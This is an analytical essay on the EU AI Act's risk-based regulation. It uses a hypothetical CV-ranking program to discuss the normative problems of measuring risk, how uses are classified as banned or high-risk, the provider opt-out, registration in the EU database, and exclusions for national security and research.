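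A deeper objection is that the people who assess a risk disagree about which values and concepts to apply, and therefore about what to measure. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) calls this normative ambiguity. More data would not resolve the disagreement.

Suppose, for example, that 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 20 of the women and 40 of the men have the required certificate. A program that selects exactly those 60 people makes no errors for either group, so it shows no gap on a measure based on error rates. But it shows a large gap in selection rates, 20 per cent against 40. To close that gap while still selecting 60 people, the program would have to select ten women without the certificate and reject ten men who have it. How severe the discrimination is depends on what one thinks fairness requires, and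 perhaps on why fewer women had the certificate.

Orwat and colleagues find similar disagreements about privacy, human dignity and the common good. Common privacy metrics measure anonymity or secrecy, whereas German constitutional law also protects people's freedom to form their own identity without worrying about what others do with their data. The principle of human dignity forbids treating a person as a mere object, but nobody has turned it into criteria a software tester could apply, and the common good is even vaguer.

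Dignity can also be a reason against statistical judgement itself. A Finnish tribunal ruling on automated credit decisions objected to the use of protected characteristics. It also found statistics about other people an inadequate basis for judging a particular applicant's creditworthiness. A more accurate model would not resolve this second objection, because it would still learn from data about other people.

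Orwat and colleagues acknowledge that quantifying risks to rights would let regulators set thresholds, compare designs and monitor a system over time, but they list eight problems with it. One is that a single metric rarely suits every setting. For example, doctors usually worry more about missing a disease, while criminal courts worry more about convicting an innocent person. Another is that assessments tend to omit whatever nobody has measured, including the possibility of not using AI at all.

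Their strongest claim is that a law which accepts that a certain percentage of people will have their rights violated treats those people as having less than equal moral worth. This goes too far, because every criminal court convicts some innocent people, and having courts does not imply that those people matter less. The argument works better when the errors fall repeatedly on the same group. If a hiring program wrongly rejects 2 per cent of applicants, the objection is stronger when most of those rejected are disabled than when anyone might be among them.

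### Rights as the thing at risk and as the measure of risk

In the traditional law on physical hazards, scientists estimated how likely an event such as a reactor accident was, and politicians decided whether to accept the risk. The separation was never clean, since experts also make value judgements, but it gave each group a distinct role. Vargas and De Gregorio describe how EU digital policy has moved risk regulation away from its traditional focus on scientific evidence and towards constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy.

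The sociological analysis of the AI Act mentioned earlier, which uses Luhmann's theory, traces this change through the Commission's 2021 draft, the Council's and Parliament's versions, and the final text. The Commission's draft covered health, safety and fundamental rights. The Parliament added democracy, the rule of law and the environment, which the final Act placed under Charter rights. Negotiators added systemic risks from general-purpose models late in the process, but no draft contained a rule for comparing one kind of harm with another.

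The analysis finds paradoxes in three uses of fundamental rights:

- As law, rights are supposed to be a fixed benchmark, but the Act exists because AI may make them harder to uphold.
- As values, rights are what AI puts at risk, but deciding which AI systems pose a high risk already requires a ranking of values.
- As a basis for trust, people are supposed to trust AI because it respects their rights, but they need trust only because it may not.

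The paradoxes about law and trust are less troubling than they sound. A law against burglary also presupposes that property is settled, yet it is needed because burglars threaten property. Passengers trust lifts because someone inspects them, and inspections exist because lifts can fall. The analysis is stronger on who does the trusting, since an employee whose boss uses software to evaluate staff cannot avoid the software by distrusting it.

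The paradox about values is more serious. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if the risk it poses is at least equivalent to that of uses already there. To apply this test to software that selects tenants, for example, officials would have to compare losing a home with losing a job or a university place. The Act lists factors to consider but gives no method for weighing them. The comparison is a political judgement from start to finish, with no separate scientific estimate for politicians to accept or reject. It is not arbitrary, however, because officials can give reasons and others can dispute them.

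### The case for rights instead of risks

Some critics conclude that risk is the wrong starting point, including Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), who have both worked for the digital rights group Access Now. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, they contrast the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which they call rights-based. They argue that moving away from the GDPR's approach weakens the protection of human rights, and they worry that other countries will copy the EU.

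Under the GDPR, people can ask a company what data it holds about them, whether or not the company is considered dangerous, but most duties under the AI Act depend on the system's risk class. Orwat and colleagues object that this protects people unequally, because someone whose rights are harmed by a system outside the high-risk class has the same rights as everyone else but less protection.

Legislators had alternatives to regulating AI by level of risk. According to Orwat and colleagues, the Commission considered duties that would apply whatever the level of risk. It thought these duties would make enforcement of existing rights law more effective, but rejected them because of the costs to firms and authorities. The Parliament's 2023 text included general principles for all AI systems, but negotiators later dropped them.

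But the contrast with the GDPR is less sharp than the critics suggest. The GDPR lets companies process some personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest, and it scales some of their duties to the likelihood and severity of risks. *Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) goes further and argues that, in practice, rights in both laws serve to manage risk and balance interests. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR in force, so people keep the rights it gives them.

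Orwat and colleagues themselves give a good argument for rules that apply in advance. Rights to complain and seek compensation help only people who notice that something went wrong, and applicants rejected by software often can't tell. Somebody therefore has to check the software before it causes harm. The remaining disagreement is whether every provider should have to do this or only some. A universal duty would protect people whom the drafters of Annex III overlooked, but it would also make developers of spam filters write unnecessary reports.

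### What courts already do

Defenders of the risk classes can reply that rights have always been weighed against other aims. Article 52 of the Charter allows limits on most rights if the limit has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Courts routinely assess severity without giving it a number. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about the mass storage of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice had to judge how serious the interference was before deciding what might justify it.

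The European Court of Human Rights will not let a state extradite someone who faces a real risk of torture. Freedom from torture is absolute, so no benefit can outweigh it. The court still has to assess how likely torture is in order to decide whether the risk is real, but it does not multiply that probability by anything. This resembles the severity-first approach and suggests that taking a right seriously is compatible with asking how likely a violation is.

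The reply refutes the claim that weighing rights is illegitimate in itself, but it does less to defend how the AI Act distributes the weighing. Orwat and colleagues point out that such balancing normally belongs to legislatures and the highest courts, whereas the Act in effect leaves much of it to private companies. Unlike a judge, who hears both sides, publishes reasons and can usually be overruled, the provider of a hiring program decides alone, before the program has assessed any applicants, and has a financial interest in the answer.

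### The language of calculation

CV-sorting software is high-risk under the AI Act because Annex III lists recruitment. It would remain so if legislators deleted Article 3(2), which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's draft guidelines call a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under Annex III. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecoms and energy regulator, takes a similar approach in *Risk levels*, a page that gives the definition of risk and then turns to the Act's classification rules. The definition has more influence elsewhere, particularly on what providers must do once a system is classed as high-risk, which includes testing it against metrics and thresholds.

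This complicates the governmentality reading. Dean's view of risk as a way of making reality calculable fits the provider's test reports fairly well, but it does not fit Annex III, because the drafters calculated very little. O'Malley's view that governments can also rule through uncertainty, without numerical estimates, fits the list better. Officials use judgement to decide which systems count as dangerous, and firms then produce the figures.

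The word "risk" may still affect how people read the list. Orwat and colleagues warn that numbers can make value judgements look like neutral science, and a vocabulary borrowed from engineering might have the same effect without any numbers. For example, a decision to regulate recruitment software strictly sounds less political when it is phrased as a finding that the software is high-risk.

The drafters may simply have taken the definition from existing law. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which governs checks on products, defines risk similarly. If the language of calculation shapes how people think about AI, firms and authorities should increasingly argue about classification in terms of probabilities and severity scores. They will instead argue about whether a program's task is "preparatory" or "procedural" if the wording is only inherited. The Commission's draft guidelines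 contain much more material for the second kind of argument.

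## Risk classes: how a use of AI comes to count as high-risk

The AI Act classifies systems mostly by purpose, so a provider finds a system's class by answering a series of questions, not by calculation. The provider first checks whether the product is an AI system and whether Article 5 bans what it does. Next, the provider checks whether the system is part of a product that other EU laws regulate, or whether Annex III lists its use. If Annex III lists it, the provider checks whether it can opt out. The last question is whether the system interacts with people or produces content they might take for human work. A system can be high-risk and also carry transparency duties, so the pyramid officials often use to show the classes is slightly misleading.

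The European Commission's draft guidelines are the most detailed source on which uses of AI count as high-risk. The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published the draft on 19 May. According to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

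Suppose a small firm sells a program that compares CVs with a job description, scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and shows the recruiter the twenty with the highest scores.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The firm trained its program on past hiring decisions, so the program qualifies. A spreadsheet that follows a rule an office manager typed in, such as rejecting every applicant without a driving licence, probably does not qualify. The rejected applicant may be just as badly off, but the European Commission accepts that some automated decision-making falls outside the Act.

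Some AI is outside the Act because of who uses it or why. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists exclusions for purely military and national security uses, for systems built solely for scientific research, and for people who use AI in their private lives. Open-source systems are also exempt unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties, so a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by making its system open source.

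### The bans and their exceptions

Most of the bans in Article 5 leave something legal:

| Banned practice | What stays legal |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or economic situation | Influence that is not reasonably likely to cause significant harm |
| Social scoring | Treatment that is proportionate to the behaviour and related to the context the data came from |
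| Predicting crimes from a person's profile or personality alone | Helping a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | No stated exception |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Deducing race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired datasets |
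| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three purposes, with prior permission |
| Making realistic intimate images of identifiable people | Images made with the person's explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Lawful work such as criminal investigations and safety testing |

None of these bans covers a program that scores CVs. But if the firm added a video interview and the program rated applicants' enthusiasm from their faces, the new version would be illegal, because the Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace. There would then be no need to ask whether it was also high-risk.

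A system's risk class can depend on the kind of data it uses. The European Commission considers the way a person types to be biometric data, but not the text they type. A program that detects enthusiasm in the rhythm of an applicant's typing would therefore probably be illegal, while one that detects it in the wording of a cover letter would probably be high-risk.

The boundary between high-risk uses and banned social scoring is harder to find. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk use is a program that checks job applicants' backgrounds. It combines employment records, social media history and, where the law allows, credit data, and it can flag an applicant for controversial activity online. Yet the ban on social scoring covers unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, and it is not obvious that an old quarrel on social media is related to a job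 in accounts.

### The bans and the governmentality reading

The bans are hard to read as governmentality because they look like the sovereign's law in Foucault's example of theft. The clearest example is the ban on untargeted scraping of faces from the internet. No paperwork can make such scraping legal, and a theory about steering people's free conduct adds little here.

The ban on live biometric identification has exceptions. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against certain threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to look for suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. They must consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm that would occur if they did not use the system and the system's effects on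 people's rights.

Police also need a national law that allows such use, an assessment of its impact on fundamental rights, an entry in the EU database, and permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and request permission within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results.

A company's compliance with the ban on intimate images can also depend on how well it manages risk. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, legislators suggest that the maker of an image generator could clean its training data, train the model to refuse requests and filter the output. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The ban therefore allows some residual risk,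 and the maker of a general image generator complies by doing much the same things as the provider of a high-risk system.

Balancing rights against other aims is weak evidence on its own for the governmentality reading, because courts did it long before anyone wrote about governmentality. A sceptic could add that prohibitions have always had exceptions. Killing in self-defence is legal, but that does not make the law on murder a form of risk management. However, a court judges self-defence after the event, one case at a time, while police who want to use live identification face a permanent apparatus of assessments, permits and annual reports. The governmentality reading helps to explain that apparatus.

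### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system can count as high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. CV software is neither, so this route does not apply to the firm.

The 2026 amendments narrowed this route to high-risk status, but they also added a test that depends on consequences. Software that only shortens waiting times by predicting where passengers will call a lift improves service and is not a safety component, unless a malfunction could endanger people, for example by sending the lift off with its doors open. This is one of the few places where a system's class depends directly on what could go wrong. Another amendment excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of something like radio interference.

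Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to cars and aircraft, which are listed in a separate part of Annex I. The requirements for AI in these products have to come through vehicle and aviation law.

### Why CV software is on the list

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. To count as high-risk, a system in one of these areas must also match a use listed there, and the list is exhaustive. Under employment, for example, point 4(a) lists recruitment and selection, including placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

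The European Commission gives two reasons for including recruitment among high-risk uses. The first is that hiring is the main way into the labour market, so a decision at this stage can affect a whole career. The second is that employers know much more than applicants do about the job and the other candidates. Neither reason depends on how often software makes mistakes.

The program stays in the high-risk class even if the firm has a recruiter check every score. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and this oversight does not change what the program is for. A program that leaves the final decision to a recruiter is still high-risk if it appreciably influences that decision, for instance by putting some applicants at the top of a list.

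The provider defines a system's intended purpose through its instructions, advertising, contracts and technical documents, which the European Commission considers together. This matters for general chatbots, because a recruiter can paste in twenty CVs and ask for a ranking. If the chatbot's maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the chatbot to compare candidates.

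If a chatbot's maker has clearly excluded recruitment and an employer turns the chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants anyway, the employer can become the provider and take on a provider's duties. This gives chatbot companies a reason to write careful exclusions. Applicants would probably benefit more from tests for bias, but the high-risk rules don't require a company to run them if it has successfully excluded recruitment.

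### The provider's opt-out

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system listed in Annex III out of the high-risk class if it is intended to do one of the following:

- Perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications.
- Improve the result of work a person has already completed, such as polishing a finished text.
- Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
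- Prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The opt-out never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term from the GDPR, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them. The firm's program predicts who would do a job well, so it profiles applicants. Even without this rule, the program would probably not qualify for the opt-out, because the European Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task.

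A system that does no profiling can leave the high-risk class by meeting one of the four conditions, even if some risk remains. A firm cannot remove its ranking program from the class by showing that the program harms nobody, even with excellent evidence.

A provider that opts out of the high-risk class must register its system in the EU database and write down its reasons before selling the system. Authorities can ask for the written reasons, overrule them, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

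### Changing one feature at a time

The Commission's examples make it possible to vary the firm's program and see when its class changes. The last row follows from Article 5.

| Version of the program | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and ranks applicants | High-risk | It evaluates candidates |
| Does the same, but a recruiter reviews every score | High-risk | Its purpose has not changed |
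| Searches job sites and CV databases and produces a shortlist | High-risk | It filters candidates |
| Only organises CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It does not materially affect selection |
| Only checks a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Exempt | It confirms a fact |
| Looks for bias in anonymised past decisions | Exempt | The decisions are complete |
| Looks for unusual decisions and evaluates the recruiters who made them | High-risk | It profiles the recruiters |
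| Helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy | Not in Annex III | The applicant controls it |
| Rates applicants' enthusiasm from their faces | Banned | It infers emotions at work |

The exempt database and the shortlisting tool are hard to distinguish. In the European Commission's example of a shortlisting tool, recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and technical skills, and the tool finds people who match. A recruiter who types the same criteria into the database's search box may get much the same list. The Commission also describes the database as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. This may be a slip, but it suggests that even the drafters find the conditions hard to tell apart. The mismatch makes no difference to the firm, which needs to meet only one condition.

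Classification can also depend on who controls the program. A program that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker may use the same matching technique as one that ranks jobseekers for an employer. The Commission does not class the vacancy-ranking program as high-risk if the jobseeker starts it and only the jobseeker sees the results. If an employment agency uses a similar program to decide which vacancies to show people, that program is high-risk.

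The firm might try selling its database and its ranking engine as two products. Under the draft guidelines, authorities would assess modules that work together as one system, and an exemption for one module would not apply if the combination influenced decisions about individuals. The guidelines thus address one form of the risk hacking that Gasiola and colleagues predicted, but they cannot stop a firm from removing the ranking altogether.

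### Transparency duties

Suppose the firm adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about working hours. Article 50 requires the firm to make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Under the same article, systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark their output. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data, where that is legal. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

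These duties apply in addition to any others. A separate chatbot about working hours would be subject only to the duty to disclose that it is a machine, while the ranking program would remain high-risk with or without a chatbot. At the end of 2026, the firm must already tell applicants that a machine is answering their questions, but the high-risk rules do not yet apply to the scores that decide who gets an interview.

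### How the list can change

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. The Commission must compare a new use with those already listed on eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether those affected can avoid or reverse its decisions, and how large its benefits are. Documented allegations can count as evidence of harm, so the Commission does not have to wait for statistics.

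The Commission can remove a use from the list only if it finds that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. It can add a new condition to the opt-out only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. The rules therefore make it somewhat easier to extend the high-risk class than to shrink it.

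The Commission compares new uses with those already on the list, so if legislators included a fairly harmless use in 2024, the Commission could in principle add others that are no more harmful. But it can only add uses that fall within eight areas. A chatbot that lonely teenagers treat as a friend does not obviously belong to any of them, so the Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act to make such chatbots high-risk, however strong the evidence of harm.

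### Where the list came from

The EU has not publicly explained how the criteria in Article 7 produced the original Annex III. The Commission set out its approach in a 2020 White Paper that aimed both to promote AI and to deal with its risks, and it consulted the public while preparing the law. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023) examine how the Commission used the responses and find that it disregarded the evidence on several important points, including whether one general law or separate laws for each sector would prevent harm better.

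Grozdanovski and De Cooman argue that the AI Act's drafters required the proposal to agree with the EU's values and fit its existing laws, instead of relying on facts about harm. They connect this with the Act's concern for rights, which are harder to measure than physical threats.

Disregarding a public consultation is less serious than disregarding accident statistics. People choose whether to respond, and the Commission's questionnaire offered many ready-made answers, so the results were not a reliable measure of harm. The criticism is stronger on the choice between general and sectoral rules, because hospitals and machine makers know how their own sectors work. The legislators returned to that choice in 2026, when they adopted what they called a "sectoral approach" for machinery, five years after the Commission had proposed a general law.

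Economic policy, rather than evidence of harm, may have shaped the classes. In *European Artificial Intelligence “trusted throughout the world”* (2023), Regine Paul analysed official documents and interviewed experts to find out why the Commission was drawn to the language of risk. Researchers usually explain risk-based regulation as a rational way to solve problems or as a way for regulators to gain legitimacy. Paul finds neither explanation sufficient in this case.

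Paul uses cultural political economy, which studies how descriptions of an economy help to create it. First, officials give meaning to a confusing field, for instance by calling some uses of AI intolerable and others dangerous but controllable. Then they build rules and institutions around those distinctions. Paul argues that this allowed the Commission to pursue a common European market that would be known for advanced AI trusted worldwide.

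The Act's first article supports this account because it puts the internal market and the uptake of AI before protection from harm. But the EU has no general power to legislate on human rights, so the Commission had to present the proposal partly as a market measure, whatever its motives. The interviews therefore matter because they can help separate what officials wanted from what the treaties required them to write. Paul's account explains the appeal of risk classes better than it explains their contents. A wish for trusted AI does not explain why Annex III includes software that selects employees but not software that selects tenants.

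### Is the Act risk-based enough?

Some legal scholars think risk is the right basis for AI law and criticise the Act for departing from it. They object first that legislators fixed the classes in advance instead of having someone assess each system. A tool that finds duplicate files can fall under Annex III, and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. A health app that is not legally a medical device may face almost no duties under the Act, even if its bad advice could injure someone. The duty to manage risks applies only to systems already classed as high-risk.

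They also object that the Act neglects benefits. A diagnostic program might find more tumours than its rivals, even though doctors cannot follow how it reaches its results. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that the benefit outweighs the risk, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument about a program's opacity. A related complaint is that predictable software based on logical rules can face the same strict requirements as software that learns from data, although it is easier to control.

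The objection about benefits is partly right. The Commission must consider benefits before it adds a use to Annex III, and police must consider the harm of not using live identification. But a provider cannot leave the high-risk class by showing that its product has large benefits. This flaw would be more serious if high-risk systems were banned, but they are legal, so society loses their benefits only if the duties cost so much that firms give up or never start.

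Assessing every system individually would be more accurate in principle, but if providers did the assessments they would have more room for risk hacking, and if authorities did them they would need far more staff than they have. Legislators who use a fixed list accept that some systems will be misclassified, but a firm should be able to learn its system's class before writing any code.

### How clearly can firms sort their systems?

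In the best-known test of that promise, the German organisation appliedAI tried in 2023 to classify 106 AI systems that companies use. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent to be low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40 per cent. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been between 18 and 58 per cent, while the Commission had expected 5 to 15 per cent.

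The researchers did not draw a random sample, so the percentages do not describe the whole market. They also worked from a draft of the law, without the final opt-out or the Commission's guidelines. The examples published in 2026 should settle many of the doubtful cases, and repeating the exercise with them would show how many. Some doubt will probably remain, because the example of the searchable CV database becomes unclear once someone uses the search box.

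### Classes in other countries

South Korea draws the classes differently. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has no list of banned uses. Its main class for applications is "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and for deciding on loans. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry, whereas a provider using the EU's opt-out relies on its own judgement.

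The bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies is closer to the EU's model. It bans some uses of AI and lists others, including recruitment, as high-risk. But it also provides the universal protection that critics of the AI Act want, by giving certain rights to everyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's class. People affected by high-risk systems have further rights to an explanation and human review.

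Colorado passed a law in 2024 that defined high-risk systems by their role in decisions. A system counted if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as jobs, loans, health care or housing. The law would have covered software that selects tenants. The state postponed the law's start in 2025.

All four texts put hiring software in the stricter class. This somewhat supports the realist view that legislators are responding to a feature of the software rather than inventing one, but the evidence is weaker because lawmakers elsewhere could have copied the EU's proposal. The texts differ more on housing, whether to ban anything, and who decides doubtful cases.

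## Visibility: what the classes bring into view and what they leave out

A thing is visible under a law when a document, register or measurement made under that law records it, or when the law requires someone to write it down or tell someone else about it.

Visibility is different from regulation. An employer who secretly films interviews to rate applicants' enthusiasm breaks one of the AI Act's bans, but the practice is invisible because nobody has to keep a file on banned practices. Conversely, a tool that only finds duplicate job applications escapes the high-risk duties if its provider has used the opt-out, but it still has an entry in an EU database. Visibility is also different from public knowledge. Police software can have an entry that only officials may read, and journalists can write about an app for years before any authority holds a document on it.

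### Six records and their readers

Once the high-risk rules apply, a typical system in Annex III will leave these records:

| Record | What it contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Design, training data, tests and known limits | Authorities on request; an outside assessor, if the Act requires one |
| Logs | What the system did and when | The provider and deployer; authorities on request |
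| Database entry | Purpose, inputs, basic logic, status and instructions | Usually anyone |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Who the system will affect, likely harms, human oversight | The national authority; for public bodies, a summary that anyone can read |
| Serious incident report | Deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | The supervising authority |
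| Notice | That the system makes or helps to make a decision | The person concerned, with exceptions for policing; at work, also employees' representatives |

Suppose a bank buys the small firm's ranking program to hire clerks. An applicant can look up the program in the database and read what it is for, but the database may not show that the bank uses it, because only public authorities have to register as deployers. Others may register voluntarily, according to the part of the Act's preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act requires the bank to tell applicants that it uses the program, and they depend on the bank to do so.

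The bank also does not have to assess how its hiring software affects fundamental rights, though it must do so for the software that grants loans. According to *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, this duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance.

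AI in lifts and medical devices is not in this database, because registration covers only the systems listed in Annex III. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, go into national registers instead.

### What the Omnibus removed from the register

The database entry is the main public record of a system that has left the high-risk class through the opt-out. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the draft Omnibus would have ended registration for these systems on the grounds that it was an excessive burden.

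The legislators kept the registration but deleted two fields, a short summary of the provider's grounds for opting out and the countries where the system is on sale. Both appear in Statewatch's *Annex II*, a list that the civil liberties group compiled from the original Act. The current form, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, still includes the provider's name, the product, its purpose, its status and the condition the provider relies on. A visitor to the database can therefore see that a provider regards its program as preparatory, but cannot read the provider's reasons.

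In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Union calls these entries crucial for public accountability and says that the shorter form strikes a better balance. Authorities lose little because they can still demand the provider's full written assessment, but a trade union or a journalist loses the only part of the entry that contained an argument. The shorter form also saves providers little work, since they have already written the full assessment and could summarise it in a paragraph. FRA had hoped that officials would use the database to watch how firms apply the opt-out. In its interviews, people who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk.

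It is not entirely clear when registration begins. Article 49 of the Act, which contains the duty to register, has formally applied since August 2026 because the Omnibus did not postpone the section it belongs to. But the rules that determine which uses in Annex III are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and a provider can hardly register a system as high-risk before then. Even after that date, a ranking program that was already on the market can stay out of the database until its design changes significantly.

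### Police, prisons and borders

The database lists systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section. Only the Commission and certain national supervisors, usually data protection authorities, can access it.

The entries there are also shorter. They leave out the system's inputs and logic, any certificate from an outside assessor, and the summaries of impact assessments that other public bodies must provide. If a provider has opted out of the high-risk class, the entry does not record which condition the provider relied on.

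It makes sense to keep such entries from the public, since a smuggler who knew what border software looks for could avoid it. But that does not explain why information is also missing from a section that only officials can read. A possible defence is that a leak would expose less if the database held fewer details, and supervisors can demand the full file anyway. However, a supervisor needs a reason to ask for the file, and an entry this short is unlikely to provide one.

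FRA describes a system that assesses prisoners for risks such as violence, self-harm and reoffending, and that can influence decisions on temporary leave and conditional release. An organisation that uses it said two audits had found no bias, but an expert said it appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk levels. Prisoners could not use the database to find out that the system exists or to check which account is right. A member of the public in Spain, discussing police software, asked, "how am I going to know how to complain?"

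Foucault's best-known example of power through visibility is also a prison, the panopticon, which he analysed in *Discipline and Punish* (1975). Jeremy Bentham designed it so that a guard could watch every cell without being seen. The risk assessment system creates a similar inequality, because the prison holds years of data about each prisoner, who may know nothing about the software. Registering the system lets a supervisor watch the prison but does not change the prisoner's position.

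### What providers looked for

A technical file or an impact assessment contains only what its author thought to look for. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA interviewed 38 providers, deployers and experts about AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. The systems came from Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. It also spoke to 18 members of the public, including parents and jobseekers.

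None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some tested for bias. Awareness of discrimination was higher than in a similar FRA study from 2020, but it did not always lead to action. One employer had measured its software's bias by age and gender but then took no new steps to address it. Another company held quarterly meetings about the assumptions behind its tests, but had never formally called this risk management. Under the AI Act, it would have to document that work.

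FRA was struck that no providers or deployers in education mentioned the right to education, none in employment mentioned the right to engage in work, and none in policing mentioned the presumption of innocence.

This silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because several people in education raised concerns about the right to education without naming it. They worried that reading software might misjudge children, and one deployer asked the provider to change its texts because pupils who spoke another language at home were at a disadvantage.

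A provider of dialect-recognition software, which officials use to check where asylum applicants come from, saw no risk to the right to asylum but later acknowledged that the results might influence decisions. An expert warned that if the software fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

The sample was small, and the interviews took place before firms had any detailed guidance, so the study describes their starting point and cannot be used to predict what they will do once the high-risk rules apply.

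Some interviewees asked for templates. The Commission's AI Office is developing a questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments, with FRA's help. On the governmentality reading, deployers will probably consider the rights it names and overlook many of those it leaves out. Researchers can test this prediction by repeating the interviews once the questionnaire is in use. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments where these already cover what the Act requires. This saves work, but it could carry over the narrow focus that FRA found.

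### National security

The Act does not apply to AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies this exclusion by citing the treaty article that leaves national security to the member states, and adds for defence that public international law applies.

A single procedure can fall partly inside the Act and partly outside it. FRA interviewed users of software that searches asylum hearings for information relevant to security, so that staff can report it to the security authorities. One user called those authorities "our black box" because they never send feedback. The Act can cover the software in the asylum office, but not any AI the security authorities use on the reports.

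In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exclusion may be narrower than it looks. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net* that states can escape EU law on grounds of national security only for purely governmental activity. The AI Act's exclusion also covers private companies, so it arguably conflicts with the treaties as the Court interprets them. The exclusion is also limited to systems with no other purpose. If the police and a secret service use the same software, it has to comply with the Act. Data protection law also applies if the data came from a private company, such as an internet provider.

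Vogiatzoglou suspects that the exclusion will matter little in practice, because a developer with both kinds of customer would need two versions of its product, which might not be profitable. This argument is less convincing for companies that sell only to governments. One such company makes Pegasus, the spyware that Vogiatzoglou uses as an example of governments stretching the idea of national security.

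### Research and testing

According to the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. If the firm tests its ranking program on last year's applications, it does not have to tell anyone, even if the program puts every woman at the bottom. It must describe the tests in the technical file if it later sells the program, but it does not have to produce a file if it abandons the program.

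A failed experiment on old data normally hurts nobody, and universities would struggle if every trial required paperwork. The exclusion of research and testing is harder to defend for the most capable general-purpose models, because an accident during testing can affect people outside the laboratory.

The firm generally has to register tests in real-world conditions, such as letting an unreleased program rank real applicants. Statewatch's list includes a summary of the test plan and a note of any suspension. But the public can read this entry only if the firm agrees.

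### Harms that no single file shows

Most of the Act's records describe one system, or one deployer's use of it. Suppose ten employers each have a 0.3 chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same ranking program, and it gives the applicant the same score every time, the chance is 0.3.

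Each employer's records could look the same in both cases, with 30 per cent of suitable applicants rejected. To notice the difference, somebody would have to know which employers share a program, and private employers do not have to register.

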